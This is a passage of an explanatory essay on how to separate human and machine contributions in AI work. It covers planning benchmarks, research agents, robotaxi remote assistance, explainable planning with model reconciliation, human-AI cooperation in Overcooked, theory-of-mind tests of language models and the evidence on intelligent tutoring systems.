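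Kambhampati wrote in 2023 that he had no compelling reason to believe that language models plan. That conclusion fitted GPT-4, but the best models have since done well on the test he proposed, with the names disguised and no one helping. His rule about credit has held up better. GPT-5.4 scored 33 percent alone and 100 percent with a planner, so a joint score still needs to be reported with a solo score.

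### Counting the human's work

Researchers can't always run the machine alone, because a research project may take months and nobody will send a car into traffic without support as a test. They can instead count what the person does.

*Towards a theory of AI completeness* (Shahaf and Amir, 2007) proposed a formal way to do this, partly to make progress in AI easier to measure. Computer scientists use the Turing machine, an idealized computer, to define how much work a problem takes. Shahaf and Amir's human-assisted Turing machine can also send questions to a person. The work is then measured by a pair of numbers, ⟨H, M⟩, where H is the human's share and M the machine's.

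In the planning example with 12 steps and three choices at each, H could be the number of steps the user chooses and M the number of sequences left for the machine to try. The pair ⟨H, M⟩ is then ⟨0, 531,441⟩ without help, ⟨6, 729⟩ if the user chooses six steps, and ⟨12, 1⟩ if the user chooses every step. All three cases end with the same correct plan, so counting successes would not distinguish them.

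Now suppose the machine has time to try only 10,000 sequences. A human must then make at least four of the twelve choices, because eight steps have 3^8, or 6,561, possible sequences and nine have 3^9, or 19,683. If a better planner could rule out one of the three actions at every step without losing the right plan, it would have only 2^12, or 4,096, sequences to try and would need no human choices. That would be progress on the intelligence problem, but the joint success rate would stay at 100 percent.

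The model's weak point is its unit of human work. In its basic form, the model treats a person as a component that answers certain kinds of question, each in a fixed time. If "What is the whole plan?" were an allowed question, the result would be ⟨1, 1⟩, which looks excellent even though the person has done everything. A count of interventions is therefore informative only with a description of what people supplied in each one.

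### Research agents and scientific credit

This matters for recent claims about AI systems that do research. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern" that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still direct the work and set priorities. The same month, Help Net Security reported in *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* that over half of the agents' successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed human intervention.

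If agents attempted 100 such tasks and succeeded at 60, with people intervening in 31 of the 60, then the agents completed 29 without help. Their success rate on their own would be between 29 and 60 percent, because they might have completed some of the other 31 anyway. Rerunning those 31 tasks without intervention would narrow the range. Knowing what the interventions were would also help, since granting access to a file is very different from pointing out that an experiment tests the wrong thing.

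OpenAI deserves some credit for not publishing only the successes, as a company that wanted to exaggerate its agents' independence could have done. The figure supports the claim that the agents do a large share of the work on tasks of this length, but not that they can usually do such tasks unaided.

Anthropic instead measures who directs the work. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, it estimated that Claude "leads" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1 percent in February. Claude does this work under human supervision, and the percentage could rise while supervisors continued to catch serious mistakes. It could also understate Claude's ability if staff kept directing, out of habit, work that Claude could direct. Anthropic acknowledges that its own models made the ratings. Outside raters could check a sample of them, and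 a log of the supervisors' corrections would show how much the work Claude leads still depends on people.

Both companies at least have records of who did what. Credit is harder to assign when the human contribution came before the machine started. On September 23, 2026, as Reuters reported in *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system*, the company announced a scientific discovery made with its model. A research group in Copenhagen objected that it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude. The New York Times covered the dispute in *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?*

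The relevant question here is Kambhampati's, whether the prompts add knowledge. Claude contributed little if the group's findings already contained the main idea, however fluently it stated the conclusion, and more if the findings were observations that nobody had managed to explain. An experiment could help to decide which is true by giving the same version of Claude only what was in print at the time, running it repeatedly, and counting how often it reached the same idea. A later version would be unsuitable because its training data might include the announcement.

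A fair test would also have to account for what the scientists could have done without Claude. Their four years of work show that they contributed a great deal, but not whether they would have reached the result on their own the next month or in another four years.

King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, offers terms that would make such claims easier to compare. He defines an AI scientific assistant as a system that supports parts of research under close human direction, and an AI Scientist as one that forms hypotheses, designs and carries out experiments, interprets the results and revises its ideas, "with a specified degree of autonomy". His example is Adam, a robot his group built to study yeast genes. Adam chose experiments to distinguish between competing hypotheses, carried them out with laboratory equipment, and updated the probability of each hypothesis. "Helped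 discover" could describe anything from a literature search to most of Adam's cycle. To state the degree of autonomy, Anthropic and the Copenhagen group would have to say who proposed the hypothesis and who chose the experiments.

### Driverless cars and the pressure to improve

Driverless taxis are a good test of the claim that human help removes the pressure to improve the AI, because companies pay for every helper. In remote assistance, a person advises the car without steering it. A car that meets a row of traffic cones might send its camera images with a question about which lane is closed. The person answers, and the car drives on under its own control. Steering the car remotely would be a far larger human contribution, of the kind some household robots have depended on.

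Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors, provides the best evidence for the objection. In November 2023 its chief executive, Kyle Vogt, wrote that people assisted its cars 2 to 4 percent of the time, which he said was already low enough that reducing it much further would save little money. Human help had made it inexpensive to leave a remaining weakness unfixed, as the objection predicts. Cruise also told CNBC that its cars got help every four to five miles. The two measures give very different impressions of the same operation, and neither shows how many trips would have failed without help.

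Waymo, which runs a larger service, told Senator Edward Markey in February 2026 that about 70 remote assistants were on duty at a time for a fleet of roughly 3,000 cars. Even if only half of the cars were on the road, each assistant would have covered about 20 of them. Nobody can steer 20 cars at once, so the software must have done nearly all of the driving. But the ratio doesn't show how hard the questions were, and a few human answers could have settled the most difficult choices, as in the planning example.

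In December 2025, a power failure that put out traffic lights across much of San Francisco left Waymo's cars short of human help. The cars could treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and by the company's account they crossed more than 7,000 of them that day. But the software sometimes sent requests for a person to confirm that it was safe to go. So many requests arrived at once that a backlog formed, and some cars waited in the road and added to the congestion.

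The cars could apparently handle many of these junctions on their own, so some of the human help was a precaution. Waymo said that it had introduced the confirmation checks early in its deployment, and that it would adapt them to its current scale and update the software so that cars could proceed more decisively in a power failure. Human help did not remove the pressure to improve in this case, but it may have delayed the improvement until the cars sent more requests than the available staff could answer.

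## The view that working with people widens the field

Kambhampati answered the cheating objection by arguing that a human in the loop makes the intelligence problem larger. He gave two reasons in his 2018 address. First, people may have developed their brains mainly to cooperate and compete with each other, and less to escape lions and tigers. If so, reasoning about other people is central to intelligence, and AI researchers who leave people out are ignoring part of their own problem. Second, a machine working with people needs abilities it would never use alone, such as guessing what someone wants or noticing that its own behavior will look strange to them.

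The two reasons are independent. Even if our ancestors' brains grew because they had to find fruit, a rescue robot would still have to work out what its commander expects. In the address, Kambhampati wrote only that brains "may have" developed for social reasons, but in the preface to their later book, Sreedharan and colleagues write that evolutionary theory "shows" it. Neither work tests the claim, and biologists disagree about it.

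### Social life and the size of the brain

The claim comes from the social brain hypothesis, the idea that primates evolved large brains to cope with life in groups. An animal does better if it knows who is allied with whom, and the number of pairs to keep track of rises from 10 in a group of 5 to 1,225 in a group of 50. In 1992 the anthropologist Robin Dunbar found that primates living in larger groups tended to have a larger neocortex (the brain's outer layer) relative to the rest of the brain.

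Alex DeCasien, Scott Williams and James Higham (2017) challenged the hypothesis in *Primate brain size is predicted by diet but not sociality*. They compared more than 140 primate species, a much larger sample than in earlier studies, and allowed for body size and for the resemblance between closely related species. Diet predicted brain size, but group size and the other measures of social life did not. Fruit eaters had larger brains than leaf eaters of similar weight.

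This result doesn't explain why fruit eaters have larger brains. Fruit is harder to find than leaves, so eating it may require a better memory. But fruit also contains more energy, so it may simply fuel a larger brain. Dunbar and Susanne Shultz argued the same year that diet limits how large a brain an animal can support, while social life gives the animal a use for a large brain.

Lauren Powell, Karin Isler and Robert Barton (2017) give a reason to distrust both sides in *Re-evaluating the link between brain size and behavioural ecology in primates*. They ran the same analysis on two large datasets. In both, they found links between brain size and both diet and the area an animal ranges over, but little support for a link with group size. However, the results varied between the datasets even for the same species, and the researchers doubted that such correlations can reveal why brains evolved.

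Kambhampati's claim is about humans, only one of those species. In *Inference of ecological and social drivers of human brain-size evolution*, Mauricio González-Forero and Andy Gardner (2018) modeled human brain growth directly to calculate how large a brain and body would evolve under different mixtures of challenges. The mixture that best matched real humans was 60 percent ecological (such as finding food alone), 30 percent cooperative, and 10 percent competition between groups. On this estimate, cooperation mattered a good deal but was not the main cause. The percentages depend on the model's assumptions about how brain tissue turns into skill.

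Brain size is also a poor guide to what a brain does well. In 2007 Esther Herrmann and colleagues gave the same tests to chimpanzees, orangutans and two-year-old children. The children did about as well as the chimpanzees on problems about space, quantity and cause, but far better on social problems, such as learning a solution by watching someone else. The comparison favored the children somewhat, since they were watching their own species and the apes were not. Even so, the study is better evidence for Kambhampati's view than brain size is, because it suggests that social skill distinguishes people from other apes at an early age.

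Kambhampati's conclusion doesn't depend on the claim that brains grew *mainly* for social reasons, which the evidence does not support. People need intelligence to work with others, whatever first enlarged their brains, so working with others is part of the intelligence problem.

### Three models and two ways to be understood

The case for widening the field therefore rests mostly on the claim about abilities. Kambhampati's slides describe an experiment in which 50 pairs of people carried out a simulated search in the video game Minecraft. One person played a robot inside the building, and the other, the operator, directed the search from outside. Operators found the work harder when the "robot" didn't know about their difficulties. A person playing the robot can use ordinary theory of mind once told of those difficulties, but a real robot needs some explicit way to represent them.

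A planner's model describes the starting state, the goal and the actions. Each action has a cost, preconditions that must hold before it, and effects that hold after it. A robot working alone needs one such model, but in Kambhampati's account a robot working with people needs three.

| Model | What it contains | What the robot uses it for |
|---|---|---|
| R | The robot's own actions, map and goal | Finding plans that work |
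| H | The robot's estimate of the person's goals and abilities (the user model) | Helping, and staying out of the way |
| E | The robot's estimate of what the person believes about R (the second-order model) | Behaving understandably |

R and E often differ, because the person has an old map or has never read the robot's manual. A plan that is optimal in R may then look wasteful or impossible in E. The robot can either change its plan or change the person's beliefs.

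Changing the plan is called explicable planning. Among all the plans that work in R, the robot picks the one that minimizes

cost of the plan in R + w × distance from the plan the person expects

where w sets how much the person's expectations matter. With w at zero, the robot ignores them. As w rises, it accepts a costlier plan in order to do what the person would predict. The distance can come from comparing the robot's plan with the best plan in E. Alternatively, people can label each of a robot's actions with the task it seems to serve, leaving an action blank if it makes no sense to them. The robot then learns to predict the labels and avoids plans with many blanks. Roboticists study a related property, legibility, which concerns how early an observer can tell a robot's goal.

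Changing the person's beliefs is called model reconciliation. The robot keeps its best plan and looks for the smallest set of corrections to E that makes this plan optimal in the corrected model. If the corrections showed only that the plan works, the person could still ask why the robot didn't choose a better one. Every correction must also agree with R, or the method could produce lies.

### The robot that tucks its arm

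Chakraborti and colleagues introduced model reconciliation in 2017 with an example that Kambhampati reused in his address. Fetch is a wheeled robot with one arm. Before it moves, it has to tuck in the arm and lower its torso, or it may topple over. Tucking the arm also lowers the torso, but the robot can lower its torso separately by crouching.

Fetch has to carry a block from one place to another. Its best plan is to pick up the block, tuck, move, and put down the block. The person knows none of the special rules and expects Fetch to pick up the block, move, and put it down, so the tuck looks to the person like a waste of time. Fetch cannot simply skip the tuck to meet this expectation, because it might fall over while moving.

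The person's model lacks three facts: moving requires a tucked arm, moving requires a lowered torso, and tucking the arm lowers the torso. Fetch could explain all three, but it only needs to explain the first. The table shows the shortest plan the person would expect after learning different facts, counting every action equally.

| What the person has learned | Plan the person now expects | How Fetch's plan looks |
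|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Pick up, move, put down | One step too long |
| Moving requires a tucked arm | Pick up, tuck, move, put down | Optimal |
| Moving requires a lowered torso | Pick up, crouch, move, put down | Impossible |
| Tucking lowers the torso | Pick up, move, put down | One step too long |
| Moving requires a tucked arm and a lowered torso | Pick up, tuck, crouch, move, put down | Impossible |
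| Moving requires a lowered torso, and tucking lowers it | Pick up, tuck or crouch, move, put down | Optimal |

Only one of the three facts is enough by itself. Chakraborti and colleagues call it a minimally complete explanation, meaning the smallest set of corrections that makes the plan optimal.

The explanation can fail later, when the person learns more. Suppose Fetch tells the person that moving requires a tucked arm, and the next day the person reads in the manual that it also requires a lowered torso. The manual is right, but the person still doesn't know that tucking the arm lowers the torso, so Fetch's plan, which made sense yesterday, now appears to leave out a step.

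A minimally monotonic explanation avoids this. It is the smallest set of corrections that keeps the plan optimal whatever other true facts the person learns. Fetch would need to explain that moving requires a lowered torso and that tucking lowers it. If the person later learns about the tucked arm, tucking becomes the only sensible choice and the plan is still optimal. Fetch could instead give the original explanation and add that tucking lowers the torso. The extra fact is worth giving to someone who will work with the robot for months, but it may distract someone who will see it once.

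To find the smallest explanation, the program starts from E and tries corrections until the robot's plan becomes optimal, solving a planning problem to check each candidate. Ten differences between the models allow 1,024 combinations of corrections. In one Blocksworld problem, the search took 18 seconds with three differences and nearly two hours with ten. The share of corrections the robot had to give also varied. One or two out of ten were enough in a test with a simulated Mars rover, but a delivery task required four or all five.

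### Whether people understand the explanations

In their 2018 study, Chakraborti and colleagues used maps from the search-and-rescue setting to test these ideas on people. They first asked participants to play the robot and explain its routes by correcting a teammate's outdated map. The 12 people who could say as much as they liked mostly marked every difference between the maps. The researchers asked another 10 to use as little information as possible, and most of their explanations matched the program's minimal ones. So people can find minimal explanations when asked, but these results don't suggest that they prefer them.

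The set-up also encouraged the answer the researchers were looking for, because participants had to explain by correcting a map. Some added notes comparing the cost of the robot's route with a particular alternative. Others left out facts that the teammate could infer from watching the robot go through a passage. Overall, participants were more confident that map corrections were necessary than that they were sufficient.

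In a second experiment, 27 people played the commander. They looked at the robot's route on their own map and judged whether it was the best one or only workable. They earned 50 points for a right answer, lost 20 for a wrong one, and lost 5 if they asked for an explanation. Those who asked usually judged correctly. Participants asked much less often when the robot took the route that looked best on their own map, but still did so about a third of the time.

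That third may reflect the scoring more than explicable planning. A right answer was worth 70 points more than a wrong one, so giving up 5 points for an explanation made sense if it raised the chance of being right by just over 7 percentage points. The players also believed they would lose 400 points for approving an impossible route.

The study also measured what it costs to conform. On average, the robot's best plans cost 5.5 and needed 2.5 corrections to explain. Fully explicable plans needed no explanation but cost 16. Plans in between cost 8.5 and needed one correction. The robot can choose among them by minimizing

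number of corrections + a × extra cost of the plan

where a is the number of corrections that one unit of extra cost is worth. With these averages, explaining the best plan scores 2.5, the compromise scores 1 + 3a, and conforming scores 10.5a. The robot should therefore explain if a is above 0.5, compromise if it is between about 0.13 and 0.5, and conform if it is lower. The averages come from different sets of maps, so the thresholds are only an illustration. The right value also depends on the person. Some players asked for explanations almost every time and others rarely did.

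*Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) describes model reconciliation as a natural and effective way to explain such plans to people. The experiments support "effective" in that people understood the corrections, but did not compare the method with another style of explanation. Most participants were young men who had time to study a simple map.

A larger limitation is that the researchers gave the robot the person's model. *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020) notes that the original method assumes this model is known. By the standard Kambhampati applies to language models, the robot deserves credit for finding the explanation but not for working out what the person believed. Later work by his group relaxed this assumption. A robot that is unsure which of several models the person has can look for one explanation that works for all of them,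 or ask a question first and tailor the explanation to the answer.

The method also assumes that a person who has the right facts will find the best plan, as the planner does. In *Human-Aware AI*, Sreedharan (2023) separates differences in knowledge from differences in reasoning ability and in vocabulary. The Fetch example involves only a difference in knowledge. Someone might know all three facts about Fetch and still fail to see why it tucks its arm, or might not know what "torso" means on a robot.

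Researchers also disagree on how to find out what people believe about a machine. Sanchez, Yun and colleagues (2027) point out in *Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction* that some studies interview users, some ask them to predict what the system will do, and others have them draw it. These methods rest on different assumptions about what a mental model is, so their results are hard to compare. Mistaken beliefs can cause harm. For example, a programmer who wrongly thinks that a coding agent cannot read the files on a certain list may unintentionally let it send confidential data to another company.

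### Cooking with copies and cooking with people

Experiments with the video game Overcooked test whether a machine that performs well without people needs anything more to work with them. Two cooks share a cramped kitchen, where they put onions in a pot, collect the soup and deliver it. Both get the same score, so neither gains by outdoing the other.

Programs have mastered chess and Go by playing against copies of themselves. This works well in contests where one side's loss is the other's gain, because a program that does well against the best opponent should do at least as well against a worse one. But in cooperative tasks, a program that works well with its copy may still work badly with a person. Suppose two copies learn to always walk clockwise around a counter, so they never collide. One of them then works with a person who walks counterclockwise 70 percent of the time. If the program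 keeps walking clockwise, it gets in the person's way on 70 percent of trips. If it knows the person's habit and switches direction, this falls to 30 percent, and if it can see which way the person is heading and follow, it may fall almost to zero. More practice with its copy would not help, because walking clockwise already works perfectly for the two of them.

In *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, Carroll and colleagues (2019) trained some agents with copies of themselves and others with a simple model that imitated recorded human play. The copy-trained agents did very well together, but when partnered with the human model, they did significantly worse than the agents trained with it. A planning program also benefited from a human model, but only if it had the exact model that controlled its partner. The benefit of using a human model was weaker with real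 people, and it came from agents adapting to what their partner was doing.

The result may have been weaker because the human model was too narrow. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) compared such models with recorded games of real players and found that people varied more, for instance in how many deliveries they made themselves. An agent could therefore work well with the model but be unprepared for some real players.

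An agent can learn to work with people without human data. In *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, DJ Strouse and colleagues (2021) trained an agent with many simulated partners, including partly trained ones that still played badly. With real people, it scored higher than an agent trained with a model of human play, and people preferred it. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) reports a similar benefit from varied, imperfect partners in a study with 40 people, although agents generally scored lower with people than with other AI agents.

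These results weaken the claim that a cooperative machine needs a model of human beings in particular. They still support Kambhampati's broader point that a machine working with others needs something it would not learn alone. An agent that has worked with many kinds of partners has to find out which kind it is working with now, and that is at least a rudimentary user model.

A team's score can also fail to reflect changes in how its members divide the work. In the Overcooked study in *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium* (2026), people working with an AI partner tended to take over the deliveries and leave the onions to the AI. This change in roles made no observable difference to the score. To find out whether the AI had adapted to the person or the person to the AI, a researcher would have to look at which tasks each one did.

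### Theory of mind in language models

Language models learn from an enormous amount of writing by and about people, so they may have picked up theory of mind without anyone designing it. Many of them pass written versions of the Sally-Anne test. Early models could fail when a small change reversed the answer. In 2023 the psychologist Tomer Ullman gave GPT-3.5 a story about a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate". The model correctly predicted that someone who read the label would expect chocolate. It still predicted this when the bag was transparent, even though the person could see the popcorn.

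A model may also predict what someone will do and then fail to use the prediction. *Theory of Mind Benchmarks are Broken for Large Language Models* (Matthew Riemer and colleagues, 2025) reports that models that answered questions about their partners well often adapted poorly to them, even when the partner followed a very simple strategy. A human-aware system has to adapt, so games are a more relevant test than stories.

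*Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) used two games to compare models from 2025 with people. In the inspection game, an employee chooses whether to work or shirk while an employer chooses whether to inspect. The employer was a program that learned from the employee's choices and accounted for its own influence on them. To play well, the employee therefore has to consider what the employer expects, which is a very simple second-order model. Over 150 rounds, GPT-5 earned 0.533 points per round and people earned 0.545, a difference that could be due to chance.

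The other game was rock-paper-scissors against three programs of increasing sophistication. The simplest did not reason about the player, the second predicted the player's move, and the third also accounted for what the player would predict. GPT-5 scored higher than people against all three. Its advantage was largest against the most sophisticated program, where people did slightly worse than against the simplest.

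The comparison was not quite equal. The models had no time limit and saw a record of the last ten rounds at every turn, while people had three or four seconds to choose and had to remember the earlier rounds. Sohail and colleagues acknowledge that giving people the same record would have made the test stronger. GPT-5's lead at rock-paper-scissors may be partly due to better memory.

Another of their results shows how hard it is to interpret success. When they asked some weaker models to predict the employer's choice before making their own, all of those models earned more. DeepSeek's payoff rose from 0.359 to 0.502 points per round, though its predictions were no better than chance. Gemini 2.0 Flash earned over 50 percent more, though its predictions were worse than chance. DeepSeek had previously worked in only about 1 percent of rounds, so an adaptive employer could easily catch it shirking.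 With the new prompt, it worked in 40 percent. Much of its gain probably came from becoming less predictable, which doesn't require insight into the employer.

Researchers disagree about what such scores mean partly because they want to know different things. Some say a system has theory of mind if it predicts and responds to other minds well enough. Others want evidence that it represents beliefs and reasons from them. Sohail and colleagues looked for this evidence by fitting mathematical models of reasoning to the choices. A model with second-order beliefs fitted GPT-5 best in the inspection game, but it underestimated how often GPT-5 changed its choice. Several processes can produce the same choices, and outsiders cannot inspect GPT-5's internal workings.

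The disagreement matters in practice when circumstances change, because a system that had learned only the usual patterns of the Sally-Anne story would be unreliable for a rescue commander whose beliefs were wrong in some new way. Neither game tests this well, because both have a few fixed moves and a programmed opponent. The results are strong evidence that leading models can adapt to another player, but they don't show that the models could work out which two facts would explain a robot's route.

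### Wider or only different

A skeptic could accept all this and still say that Kambhampati has described a different field rather than a wider one. A program that prepares tax returns needs to know tax law, but nobody thinks that tax law has widened the problem of intelligence. People may be just one more subject for a general reasoner to learn about. Model reconciliation gives this objection some support. What the program searches for is new, but it uses a standard method to search through combinations of corrections and an ordinary planner to check them.

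Kambhampati's best reply is that people, unlike tax law, form expectations about the machine and act on them, which changes what counts as a right answer. In ordinary planning, the best plan follows from the robot's own model, but in human-aware planning, the same robot in the same building may need one plan for a commander with an old map and another for a commander with a new one. The robot cannot choose between them by planning better from its own model, just as the Overcooked agents could not learn a person's habits by practicing with copies of themselves.

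Cooperation usually offers no strategy that is safe with everybody, and this is a better reason to call the problem new than the presence of other people. The skeptic can point out that AI researchers already studied machines that deal with other minds. The poker program Libratus, one of Kambhampati's examples of AI in opposition to people, beat leading professionals in 2017. But Libratus aimed for a strategy hard for any opponent to exploit, so it had little need to know what a particular player believed.

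Whether task skill and social skill belong to one field also depends on whether one carries over to the other. The evidence is mixed. The Overcooked agents trained only with copies of themselves were excellent at the cooking task but poor partners. GPT-5, a general-purpose model that had learned from human writing, did well in both of Sohail and colleagues' games. If general models keep acquiring social skill this way, it is part of the intelligence problem, but there is less need for separate research to develop it.

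There is less evidence that social skill improves solitary work. Sreedharan and colleagues concede in their preface that nothing yet shows that emotions make an AI agent better on its own. One of Kambhampati's slides cites a 2016 briefing under the title "The Path to General AI goes through Human-Aware AI", which is a much stronger claim than that working with people widens the field. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved more of the hard planning tasks than a champion planning program, and those tasks involved no people. A machine can evidently solve many such problems without a second-order model, though it would still need one to explain its plan to somebody with the wrong map.

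## Intelligent tutoring: who does the work and who learns

The purpose of a tutoring program is to change what a student can do. If it does the student's algebra exercises and the student still cannot solve the next problem, it has failed, even if every answer is right.

Tutoring can also reverse the trick of the Mechanical Turk, in which a hidden person did the work credited to a machine. A homework chatbot may do the work while the student gets the credit, so the student needs a solo test, an exam without the tutor.

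A good exam result alone does not show that a tutoring program accurately tracked what the student knew. People who spend an hour on algebra problems usually improve, whether or not software tracks their knowledge. To find out what the program adds, researchers have to compare practice with the program to similar practice without it.

### From missing facts to faulty procedures

Researchers in this field usually call the user model a student model. SCHOLAR, which Jaime Carbonell described in 1970, taught the geography of South America from a network of linked facts. It was an early mixed-initiative system, in which both the program and the student could ask questions. Carbonell suggested representing a student as an imperfect copy of the network, with some facts missing or wrong.

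Many mistakes in arithmetic come from consistently following a wrong procedure rather than from missing facts. BUGGY, which John Seely Brown and Richard Burton described in 1978, had a library of these faulty procedures for subtraction. Suppose a pupil says that 52 − 17 is 45 instead of 35. The pupil may be taking the smaller digit from the larger in each column, which gives 7 − 2 = 5 and 5 − 1 = 4. Or the pupil may be borrowing correctly to get 12 − 7 = 5, but forgetting to reduce the 5 in the tens column to 4.

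Both faults give 45, so this answer doesn't show which one the student has. The problem 52 − 18 would show it, because the first fault gives 46 and the second gives 44. A good student model therefore helps to choose the next question as well as the explanation. Brown and Burton used BUGGY as a game for trainee teachers, who set problems for a simulated pupil and tried to work out what it was doing wrong.

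A library of this kind covers only the faults its designers anticipated. Pupils also make careless slips, and some switch from one wrong method to another.

### Two loops

Kurt VanLehn, a researcher on tutoring systems, later described these programs as running two loops, one inside the other. The outer loop runs once per task and chooses the student's next task. The inner loop runs once per step within a task and gives feedback and hints. A program with only an outer loop might set a suitable equation and mark the final answer, while one with both would also respond to each line of the student's working.

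The best-known programs with both loops are the cognitive tutors, which John Anderson and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University began building in the early 1980s to test a theory of how people learn skills. The theory represents a skill as a set of if-then rules. The first tutors taught geometry proofs and programming in LISP, and an algebra course followed in the 1990s.

Their inner loop uses model tracing, which compares each step the student takes with the steps that the rules would produce. For the equation 3x + 5 = 20, the program accepts 3x = 15 because it matches the rule for subtracting 5 from both sides. It also accepts x + 5/3 = 20/3, because dividing both sides by 3 first is valid, though awkward. If the student writes 3x = 25, the step matches a faulty rule, adding 5 to the right side instead of subtracting it, so the program can explain the mistake. If the student writes 3x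 = 7 and no rule produces it, the program can only mark the step wrong.

This precision can take designers hundreds of hours for each hour of instruction. The method suits algebra or programming much better than history essays.

Students can also ask for hints, which become more specific until the last one gives the answer to the step. Some students click through to that last hint and copy it, a habit that Ryan Baker and colleagues called "gaming the system" in 2004. Cognitive tutors discourage this by counting a request for a hint as evidence that the student doesn't know the skill.

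Deciding when to help is harder for a tutoring system than it was for Horvitz's email assistant. His rule depends on the probability that the user *wants* help, but a student may want an answer that would teach them nothing, or may not want a hint they need.

### Estimating what a student knows

The outer loop chooses the next problem using an estimate of which skills the student has mastered. Cognitive tutors make this estimate with Bayesian knowledge tracing, which Albert Corbett and Anderson introduced in the 1990s. It treats each skill as either learned or not learned. Let L be the current probability that the student has learned the skill, and T the probability of learning it each time there is a chance to practice. Let G be the probability of guessing correctly without knowing the skill, and S the probability of a slip, which is a wrong answer from a student who knows it.

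After a correct answer, the program calculates:

L′ = L(1 − S) / [L(1 − S) + (1 − L)G]

After a wrong answer, it calculates:

L′ = LS / [LS + (1 − L)(1 − G)]

In either case, it then allows for the chance that the student has just learned the skill:

new L = L′ + (1 − L′)T

Suppose L starts at 0.30, with T = 0.10, G = 0.20 and S = 0.10, and the student answers correctly. The chance that the student knew the skill and answered correctly was 0.30 × 0.90 = 0.27, and the chance that they didn't know it and guessed correctly was 0.70 × 0.20 = 0.14. So L′ is 0.27 / 0.41, or about 0.66, and allowing for learning raises it to 0.69. If the next answer is wrong, L′ falls to about 0.22, and allowing for learning brings it back to about 0.30.

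The order of the answers affects the estimate. If the wrong answer had come first and the correct one second, the estimate would have ended at 0.49, because the student may have learned the skill in between. Three correct answers in a row would raise the estimate from 0.30 to 0.69, then 0.92, then 0.98. That is above 0.95, a common threshold for mastery, so the program would move on to another skill.

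The calculation assumes the answers are the student's own. If the student copied all three from a chatbot, the estimate would still reach 0.98. The standard version also assumes students never forget, so a skill mastered in October still counts as mastered in March.

### The older evidence

Education researchers usually report gains in standard deviations, a measure of how widely students' scores are spread. A gain of 0.2 would move an average student from the 50th percentile to about the 58th, and a gain of 0.8 to about the 79th.

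VanLehn's 2011 review, *The Relative Effectiveness of Human Tutoring, Intelligent Tutoring Systems, and Other Tutoring Systems*, compared each kind of tutoring with no tutoring. Human tutors raised scores by 0.79 standard deviations. Step-based programs, which respond to each step of the student's work, raised them by 0.76, and answer-based programs, which respond only to the final answer, by 0.31. Many researchers had expected human tutors to do much better, because Benjamin Bloom had reported in 1984 that tutoring could raise achievement by two standard deviations.

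These averages suggest that good tutoring software was nearly as effective as human tutors before language models existed. However, they come from different studies, many of them short, with different students and subjects. Researchers also tend to find larger gains on tests written to match a program than on standardized tests.

John Pane and colleagues at the RAND Corporation ran a trial closer to ordinary schooling, reported in *Effectiveness of Cognitive Tutor Algebra I at Scale* (2014). They randomly assigned 147 middle and high schools in seven US states either to use the program or to keep their existing algebra courses. They found no significant benefit in the first year. In the second, the benefit for high school students was about 0.20 standard deviations. The estimate for middle schools was similar but not statistically significant.

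The second-year students were mostly a new group, so the improvement can't be due to two years with the software. Teachers may have become better at using it. They also had a new textbook and new advice on running lessons, and their students spent more class time on these parts of the course than on the computer. The trial is good evidence that the whole course could help, but it provides little evidence about the student model on its own.

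### Practice or the student model

In VanLehn's comparison, step-based programs did much better than answer-based ones, which suggests that detailed feedback helped produce the gains. A student who reaches a wrong answer after six steps has to search for the error, while one who gets feedback on the second step can fix it at once. VanLehn also noted that human tutors rarely diagnose a student's misconceptions in detail. If so, their success depends less on an elaborate model of the student than the builders of tutoring programs had assumed.

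A direct test has to change only how the program uses its student model and keep the rest of the course the same. Chung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, did this in a five-month Python course at ten high schools in Taipei. All the students had the same lessons and the same chatbot, which gave hints but withheld answers until a student had made a real effort. Half the students worked through a fixed sequence of problems from easy to hard, while the program chose the difficulty of each problem for the other half.

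Beginners' programs seldom run correctly the first time, often because of a typing error, so ordinary knowledge tracing would have kept its estimate low even for students who understood the idea. Chung and colleagues therefore estimated three quantities for each student: initial performance, speed of learning, and the highest level the student was likely to reach. For some of the evidence, they used a language model to assess how many of a student's attempts were serious and how the student used the chatbot. Asking what a line of code does suggests more learning than asking for the answer.

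The researchers analyzed 770 of the 1,047 participants, excluding dropouts, students they had flagged for cheating, and some others. Students with the adaptive sequence scored 0.15 standard deviations higher on a written exam without AI than those with the fixed one. This is strong evidence that a student model can help, since both groups had the chatbot and plenty of practice. But further analysis suggested that the gain came through greater engagement, so the model may have helped mainly by setting problems that students were willing to keep working on.

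More practice can produce a larger gain than better-chosen practice. *How In-School Supervised Ed-Tech Support Produces Massive Learning Gains* (Oreopoulos, Keyes-Krysakowski and Agarwal, 2026) studied schools in India that used Khan Academy, a free online learning platform. Staff set aside time for practice, supervised the sessions and coordinated the content with teachers. Use rose from 7.2 to 47.4 minutes a week, or about 21 extra hours over 31 weeks, and mathematics scores rose by almost half a standard deviation. The supervision may also have helped in ways other than increasing practice, but students had hardly used the platform without it, even though it was available.

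### Language-model tutors

A language model removes much of the work of writing rules and hints, and it can respond to a mistake that no designer anticipated. It can also do the whole exercise for the student. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024; published in a journal in 2025) tested both possibilities in a trial at a high school in Turkey. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, nearly 1,000 students in about fifty classrooms took part in four 90-minute sessions during the fall of 2023.

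One group practiced with GPT Base, which worked like the ChatGPT of the time. A second group used GPT Tutor, the same model instructed to give hints without revealing the answer. Teachers had supplied GPT Tutor with solutions and common mistakes. A third group had only a textbook and notes. All three groups then took an exam without AI.

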